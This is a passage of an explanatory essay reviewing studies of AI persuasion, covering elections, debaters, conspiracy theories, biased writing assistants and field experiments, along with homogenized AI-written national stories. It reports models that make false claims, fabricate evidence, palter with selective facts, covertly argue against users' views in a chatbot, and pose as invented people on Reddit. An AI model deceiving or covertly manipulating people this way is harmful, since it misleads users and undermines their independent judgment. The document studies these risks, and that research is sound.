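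Personalization had little effect, even though it is a common worry. In some conversations, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Some later methods also used age, gender, party, ideology and other details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point.

The persuasive models were also less accurate. The team checked 466,769 claims with a search-enabled model, which rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to pack in information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the roughly 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, the effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims in each of these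 conversations, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

The false claims don't appear to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible reason for the errors is that a model that has to produce 25 facts about rail fares runs out of good ones.

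### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those experiments compared AI with no persuasion or with other AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether the other party was human. The AI side included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and four other models. In the experiments on political opinions, the researchers instructed all the models to supply information.

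The human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and the debaters also had time to prepare. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group was made up of the 87 best performers from a separate persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

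| Persuader | Persuasive effect on political opinions (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 lay persuaders and debaters, and even the highest, 9.9 points, was about 4 points below the AI average.

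They then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 returning debaters in two four-hour sessions. A tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by about a point, which could be chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

In the last experiment, each participant got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. A donation is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, although it is easy to give away a pound that a researcher has just provided. The text chat also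 suited the language model better than it suited canvassers who normally raise money in person.

### Is it just the volume of information?

The most obvious difference between the debaters and the AI is how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. Multiplying these word counts by the number of turns suggests that the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 for a coached debater.

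In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of slower, shorter replies by making the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they found it more human.

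Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. In the 2025 study, strategies that led a model to make more claims also tended to persuade more people, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

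This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but it can't be the only factor. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they ended up making four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the slow, short replies weakened the AI in some way besides limiting how much information it gave.

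It is also unclear why more claims should persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

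Some evidence supports the last possibility, which is the most worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. The AI's long, instant replies may also have left people less time to think of objections. The AI's effects did not fade any faster than the human persuaders', although psychologists generally expect opinions formed this way to be short-lived.

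### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test than policy questions, because many voters have already picked a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one candidate or the other before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them.

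In a US study, three rounds of messages with an AI chatbot moved people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, compares this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbots moved opponents toward a candidate more than they strengthened existing supporters' preferences.

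The effects on voting intentions need careful reading because they come from comparing people whom the models pushed in opposite directions, with no neutral group. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The changes from before to after the conversation were smaller, at 2.1 and 1.4 points.

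The gaps were much larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and in Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki). The effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs reached double digits. The most likely explanation is that few people already had firm opinions about psychedelic drugs, while Americans had little left to learn about Trump by the autumn of 2024.

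Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by telling some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, this cut the shift in votes towards Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying factual information was still one of the strongest predictors of success among 27 rhetorical strategies. In all three countries, the models' factual claims were less accurate when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

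### How much of the effect lasts

A month after the conversations, about a third of the effect on American voters remained. In the 2025 British study, the figure was between 36% and 42%. These results impressed many people because survey researchers usually see such effects vanish.

The persuasive effects had mostly faded by the longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI or human persuaders about politics, typically 10 months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

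A change of 1.9 points ten months after one short chat is still remarkable, and hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But people usually learn a national or religious story by hearing it over many years at school, at services and on public holidays. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat a story in the same way, and these experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off.

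### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is closer to a shared narrative than an opinion about rail fares is, because it tells people who secretly runs things and what was done to them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are better at spreading such theories or at correcting them. Rand is an author of both this paper and the voter study, so much of the evidence here comes from overlapping teams with similar methods.

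Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The experiments had no control group because earlier work had found that people who talk about something else hardly change their minds.

The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

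| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the truth had no advantage on average, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard model. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, lowered it to 10%.

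Corrections generally worked well and left people believing less in the theory than they had at the start. But the corrections came immediately and from the same kind of AI that had misled people, which someone running a disinformation campaign is unlikely to arrange.

The averages don't show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory left many people thinking it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to mostly give it up.

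The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to do so accurately. Often it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief then fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It relied largely on true statements, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It is hard to police because a fact-checker who checks each claim separately may find nothing wrong.

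This can be reconciled with the 2025 British result, in which telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, if some subjects offer more true facts than others. Most arguments about housing or taxes have real evidence on both sides, so a persuader gains little by lying. Much less evidence supports the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a persuader who has to be accurate soon runs out of facts to use.

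The fourth experiment showed that a model's effect on belief can depend greatly on its developer. The researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When instructed to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

### Suggestions that finish the writer's sentence

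All of these people knew they were in a discussion, but a writing assistant can influence someone who thinks they are just doing their own work. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short statement on whether social media is good or bad for society. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. The participants then answered a survey on the same question.

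Some of the same researchers, led from Cornell University, have since tested the idea on a wider range of issues, including the death penalty. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People who wrote with a biased assistant gave survey answers closer to the assistant's position than they otherwise would have, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence.

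The assistant also had a stronger effect than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text. The researchers think this is partly because the assistant leads people to include the suggested views in their own writing, and people may come to believe what they have written. But that can't be the only cause, because attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

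Warning people before or after the task did not help. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers: "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted."

For shared narratives, this may matter more than the larger effects in the chat experiments. Few people will argue about politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid to. But press officers, teachers and ministers' speechwriters write for their jobs, and many already use AI to do it. If the assistant's text favours one version of a company's or a country's past, the writer may adopt that version and publish it under their own name.

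### From opinions to shared stories

Stories were not especially persuasive in these experiments. One of the eight strategies in the 2025 study was to have the model share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative, which was less persuasive than supplying facts. In the 2026 study, the human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

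However, an anecdote that helps win an argument about housing is very different from a story about who a people are. The Agta tale of the sun and the moon contains no checkable claims, and people don't come to feel Polish by reading a list of facts about Poland. If AI persuades mainly through the volume of information, its advantage may be smaller for myths than for policies, but it could be just as large for ideologies, which make many claims about how the world works. These experiments did not test either idea, since they mainly measured opinions, votes, donations and belief in particular conspiracy theories. They involved identity only indirectly, through people's loyalty to a party or candidate.

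The main outcomes also don't measure what participants thought other people believed. Those were the beliefs that changed in Quialana when people heard the soap opera in public. A chatbot conversation is private, so it is more like the CD than the loudspeaker. Another of the eight strategies had the model tell participants that others agreed with the position, but the researchers measured only whether participants then agreed with it themselves.

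In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues also measured how willing people were to express their beliefs publicly. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had a much weaker effect on posting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised the share willing to post in support by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance, even though they had raised belief by more than 20.

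Participants may have worried about looking foolish. The posts were also only hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread real conspiracy theories. Still, if people behave this way outside the experiment, a model could persuade a great many of them of a conspiracy theory without them learning how many others also believed it.

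## Do these effects appear outside experiments?

AI's measured effects on political opinion have so far been much smaller in everyday use than in the laboratory. The most direct test is a field experiment from November 2026, in which some people used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved about a tenth as far as those of people who had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

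### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an unmodified chatbot. Another used a custom version that, without telling users, argued against their existing view on a policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The rest used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their mind.

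The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which could well be due to chance in a study of this size. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a two-option version of the policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation had about the effect that survey experiments would predict, which rules out the explanation that these people, or this policy, were unusually resistant to persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points immediately after a conversation.

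Kalla attributes the gap to the fact that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives it no opportunity to discuss economic policy. If only one user in ten raised the subject, and each of them moved as far as people did in the openly persuasive conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the observed figure. But the subject may instead have come up fairly often, and the chatbot's arguments may have had little effect because they were included in answers about something else.

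If the covert arguments failed only because people seldom asked about the policy, the same chatbot might be much more effective on a question many people ask, such as whom to vote for in the week before an election.

### Getting people to listen

Laboratory experiments pay people for their attention. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks this removes most of the difficulty of persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

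Some of the researchers behind the laboratory results agree. David Rand told AIhub, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is a high bar. The team behind the large British experiments says in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* that AI persuades best through sustained, information-dense conversation, which may be the hardest thing to get outside a study.

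*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts these volunteers with the people a political canvasser meets, who may slam the door. Volunteers may also hold their beliefs less strongly than other people, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon's earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that people already discount information from politicians and news outlets they dislike, and will probably do the same with AI.

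A simple calculation shows how quickly a large effect can shrink. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points, but only 1% of voters talk to it. The average across all voters moves by

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 points.

If a third of the effect survives for a month, as it did among American voters in the laboratory, the average at that point is only about 0.03 points from where it started. If the other side has an equally persuasive chatbot that reaches as many people, the two campaigns roughly cancel out. A laboratory experiment measures only the 10-point effect.

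Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include inventing ideologies and creating common knowledge, and gives more weight to AI's apparently modest impact in the world than to its success in the lab. However, low impact is weak evidence of low ability, because even a skilled persuader changes few minds without access to an audience.

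### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to get people's attention. In its first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, an increase that fell to about 5 points after five weeks. The team then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey.

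They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms, including one that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, so the 1% in the calculation above is not especially pessimistic.

The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by its lasting effect. For example, a $3.68 conversation with a lasting effect of 0.05 costs about $74 per persuaded voter.

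| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey-takers | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

AI looks cheaper than video in this table because Chen and colleagues assume that the chatbot works as well in the world as it did in the survey, but that a video loses 99% of its effect. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect a real advertisement would keep, and used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

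Better models could make chatbot persuasion cheaper, but they would not increase the number of people willing to talk. In the 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots had overtaken campaign advertisements on immigration, with an effect of 20 percentage points compared with 13.5. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot costs in the table would fall by about a third. By the 2025 estimates, showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The survey company has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes.

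### When a small average still matters

A few thousand votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In a state with 5 million voters, a chatbot that talks to 1% of them and changes the vote of one in fifty of those would change 1,000 votes. But a campaign would have to know in advance which state will be that close, and its opponents might use chatbots there too.

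A weak effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a popular assistant moves each daily user by only 1 point, the size of the covert effect in Kalla's experiment. If the 24% of American adults who use chatbots daily all used this assistant, the average across the adult population would move by 0.24 points, more than twice as far as in the example of the highly persuasive campaign chatbot. If most adults used it daily, the average would move by more than half a point.

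These users would not have to be persuaded to start a conversation, and an opposing campaign would not have an equal chance to reply. However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view. An owner who wanted to move everyone in the same direction would also be addressing many people who already agreed, and their views could not shift as far.

Chen and colleagues warn that anyone who gained control of an assistant people trusted for political information could use it for mass persuasion. Campaigns try to influence chatbots on a smaller scale. Jordan Haines is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office. In *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has an interest in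 saying so, because the team has built a system for campaigns to use. But campaigns don't have to buy the attention of a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate, as they would with advertising.

ChatGPT may give voters different answers to the same question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the midterms, once with the system's memory on and once with it off. The centre notes that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and use that when asked for voting advice. An audit that uses a blank account would miss any such differences.

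### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, American political campaigns made a serious attempt to use AI to talk with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI", but Parsi's campaign still used chatbots to text voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

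According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot. Of those who answered, between 10% and 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that means 170 answered and 17 to 34 stayed for at least an hour. These figures measure reach and engagement, not how many voters changed their minds, and some of those who answered may have been supporters already.

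Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to a count that Tadepalli cites. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Spending is even weaker evidence about persuasion than the reply rate, because it doesn't measure how many people watched the advertisements or what they thought afterwards.

Tadepalli tries to infer the effect from the election results. If AI messages had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against the idea that AI advertising swung the election towards Republicans, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. A four-point error would hide a shift of a tenth of a point, and the polls would already include anyone the advertisements had persuaded before polling took place.

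### Secret accounts on Reddit

One experiment did record people changing their minds in an ordinary online setting. Researchers in Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the comments that changed their view. Users did not know they were debating with AI or taking part in a study.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, says they wanted evidence from a large field experiment because experts had warned that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion and shape narratives. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid contractors rated arguments that GPT-4o wrote for the same sort of debate, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

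Some accounts used made-up personal histories. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The people who replied had not consented to the experiment, and some may have trusted a comment because of an invented experience. Linch condemns the study as unethical but argues that the lack of consent makes it more realistic, because real propagandists wouldn't ask for consent either.

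With Reddit's permission, the forum's moderators later released an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used it in *How Far Did They Go?* to study how the accounts took on identities, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

The result is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it looks. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The accounts' rank among users also doesn't show how many minds they changed, because the typical user may change very few. The false biographies make it hard to tell how much of the success came from the arguments.

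### Propaganda by foreign governments

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the use of ChatGPT in influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli calls these operations "*hilariously* ineffective". The first report rated five of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. None scored above 2, so none gained traction with real audiences. Many of them used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else did.

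These ratings again measure reach, and they cover only operations that OpenAI caught. A more careful operation might avoid detection or run a model on its own computers. The ratings also date from 2024, and models have become far more capable since. Better writing alone would not bring these accounts an audience, but many accounts acting together might make an idea look popular even if nobody found any single post convincing.

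### What a study of a few weeks would miss

The strongest evidence against large effects covers one economic policy and eight weeks of use, but shared narratives form over many years. Small effects could add up or wear off over that time.

Suppose that the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is real and that every further eight weeks adds the same amount. If none of it fades, the total after a year is about 0.22, more than half the effect of the open conversation. If only a third of the accumulated effect survives each eight-week period, the total *T* settles where

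*T* = 0.034 + *T*/3, which gives *T* = 0.051.

On that assumption, a lifetime of use would have little more effect than the first two months. Telling these cases apart would require a much longer experiment than Kalla's.

A study would also have to measure more than private attitudes, since *Musekeweya* would have looked like a failure in a survey of beliefs alone. An experiment that assigns scattered individuals to different chatbots can also miss effects that spread when people talk to each other. Such spillovers between villages accounted for most of RTLM's estimated effect on militia membership.

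Institutions don't have to compete for attention as campaigns do. Pupils, for example, have to attend history lessons. If a ministry uses a model to draft the textbook, only the officials who approve the draft have to be satisfied with it, and a generation of children will then read it whether or not they would have chosen to ask an AI about the nation's past.

Ideologies currently lose followers and change as people pass them on. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online forum post, suggests that highly persuasive AI might remove many of these limits, which would favour the ideologies that spread most aggressively. People might then let their children see only material that matched their own ideology, for fear that somebody else's AI would manipulate the children. This is speculation, and the weak results from everyday use give little reason to think current systems are nearly this persuasive.

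Relying on institutions could also backfire. Simon observes that people in many countries already dislike the use of AI by governments, political parties and the news media, and expect it to make those institutions worse. If parents learned that a model had drafted the textbook, they might put less trust in the ministry and its version of the nation's history.

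## Do AI systems tell the same stories?

AI-written stories resemble one another much more closely than human-written ones do, even when the models come from rival companies. They are alike mainly in plot and theme, so the resemblance can remain even when the wording differs greatly. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. Readers can't detect it from a single story, which may be good on its own. A ministry that asked a model for a national story would probably see nothing wrong with the result unless it also saw the stories neighbouring ministries had received.

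### Which of two stories is closer?

Narrative similarity is how alike two stories are in their themes, events and outcomes, regardless of wording. People find it hard to score this similarity, but easier to judge which of two stories is closer to a third. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used this test to compare human authors with 10 models.

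Researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write short stories from suggestions. For each prompt, they chose two human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other, and had every model write two more. Annotators in India and Nigeria then looked at 100 sets of three stories and judged which of two stories was more similar to the third, the reference. The two groups agreed on 86% of the sets. When one model had written the reference and the choice was between a human story and a different model's, the annotators picked the model's story 91% of the time.

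The full comparison had 53,240 sets, so the team automated it. GPT-5 reduced each story to its abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and software identified which summaries were most similar. The results matched the annotators' judgments 82% of the time.

For most of the open and closed models, a second story by the same model beat the alternative in 80 to 90% of comparisons. A human candidate won only 30.8% of the time when the reference was another human story, and 9.2 to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model, when the reference was an AI story.

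It isn't quite fair to compare the similarity among one model's outputs with the similarity between two different people's writing. The last set of figures mostly avoids this problem because the rival candidate usually came from a different model.

The 30.8% means that a human story usually had more in common with an AI story than with another human one. Thennal D K and Hatzel think this is because the large commercial models write something close to the average human story. If stories are points scattered around a centre, at an average squared distance of *V* from it, then the average squared distance between two random points is 2*V*, so a typical story is closer to the centre than to another story. A model that always wrote the average story would therefore seem close to every human author, even though its stories had no variety.

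Forty-four prompts is a small set, and a 300-word amateur story has little room for a plot, so the exact percentages may not carry over to novels, sermons or national histories.

The sameness is easiest to see when the request is vague. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small, recent models for a story 20,000 times without giving a topic. At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the results. Just over half had a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in contemporary English novels.

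### Different companies, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known source of the claim that different companies' models give similar answers. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

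These scores are less alarming than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. Even when two answers express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. (A revised version of their paper calls this only a reference for the scale.)

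Some of the effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them. This makes the human stories in Thennal D K and Hatzel's study valuable, even though there are few of them.

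### One village festival, 236 countries

In January 2025, for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all. The prompts were identical except for the nationality.

They found the same plot nearly everywhere. The protagonist lives in a small town or comes home to one. The townspeople have lost touch with their traditions, or a developer is threatening the historic houses. The protagonist brings everyone together, usually for a festival, and the town recovers. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until a festival reintroduces them to the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit often warns a young woman that her village is out of balance with nature, and she usually responds by organising the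 community.

The local details are mostly what a foreigner might expect. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", although deep pine forests are unusual beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves his oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going home.

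The stories came from one small model, which OpenAI has long since replaced with better ones. Rettberg and Wigers also read only some of the stories, focusing on four nationalities, and had no matching set of human stories.

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, tested a similar idea on five models from three companies. They asked for children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for 193 nationalities. Then they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text, which it did almost perfectly. Next they hid the words most closely associated with each country, such as names, sports and foods. Once they had hidden 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model, the classifier did no better than chance.

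The remaining text also became more alike across countries. For gpt-4o-mini, the overlap in four-word sequences rose by 28%. Many stories shared a frame such as "loved to play ___", which the model filled with baseball for an American child and cricket for an Indian one.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models insert local words into a common template, but their test is weaker than it looks. They trained the classifier only on complete stories, so it could rely on obvious local words and may not have learned subtler differences in plot. The overlap in four-word sequences rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%, so any template is loose. Some of the similarity may also come from the prompts, since a request for a children's story about honesty leaves little choice of ending.

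The study also doesn't show whether newer models do better. Its five models are gpt-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three Llama and Gemma models of similar age. Thennal D K and Hatzel found a lot of sameness in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but they didn't ask for national stories.

### A national story without a war

National stories usually tell people what happened to them, such as wars, famines, revolutions or a struggle for independence. Rettberg and Wigers found very little of this in the AI-written stories. Romance is almost absent, serious conflict stays in the background, and nothing much changes except the mood of the village. The stories never mention the nation as such.

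The Palestinian and Israeli stories are the hardest case. Almost every Palestinian story has an olive tree. Some include soldiers, but not the words "gun" or "kill". In one, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp. The heroine organises meetings, the community paints murals, protests spread to other countries, and a peace agreement lets everybody go home. The war is more distant in the Israeli stories. Their villains are masked people who want to destroy an artwork about peace, or developers who want to build a hotel.

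One advantage of a story with no enemy is that RTLM could not have used it. Rettberg and Wigers also observe that these plots share the nostalgia of fascist myths of national rebirth without their drive to conquer other groups. But a story in which a festival settles every dispute is little help to people deciding whether to strike, resist an occupation or demand compensation for an old injustice.

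The omission probably matters more than the repetition. Ana and Ben could coordinate on a story about their river even if farmers in the next valley told the same one about theirs, but they couldn't coordinate on an event that the story left out.

A ministry would also tell the model which battles and heroes to include. Rettberg and Wigers chose a bare prompt to expose the model's defaults, and they accept that an author who develops a story in conversation with a model can get a far more interesting one. The default plot matters most when the person asking has no particular story in mind.

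### How training narrows the stories

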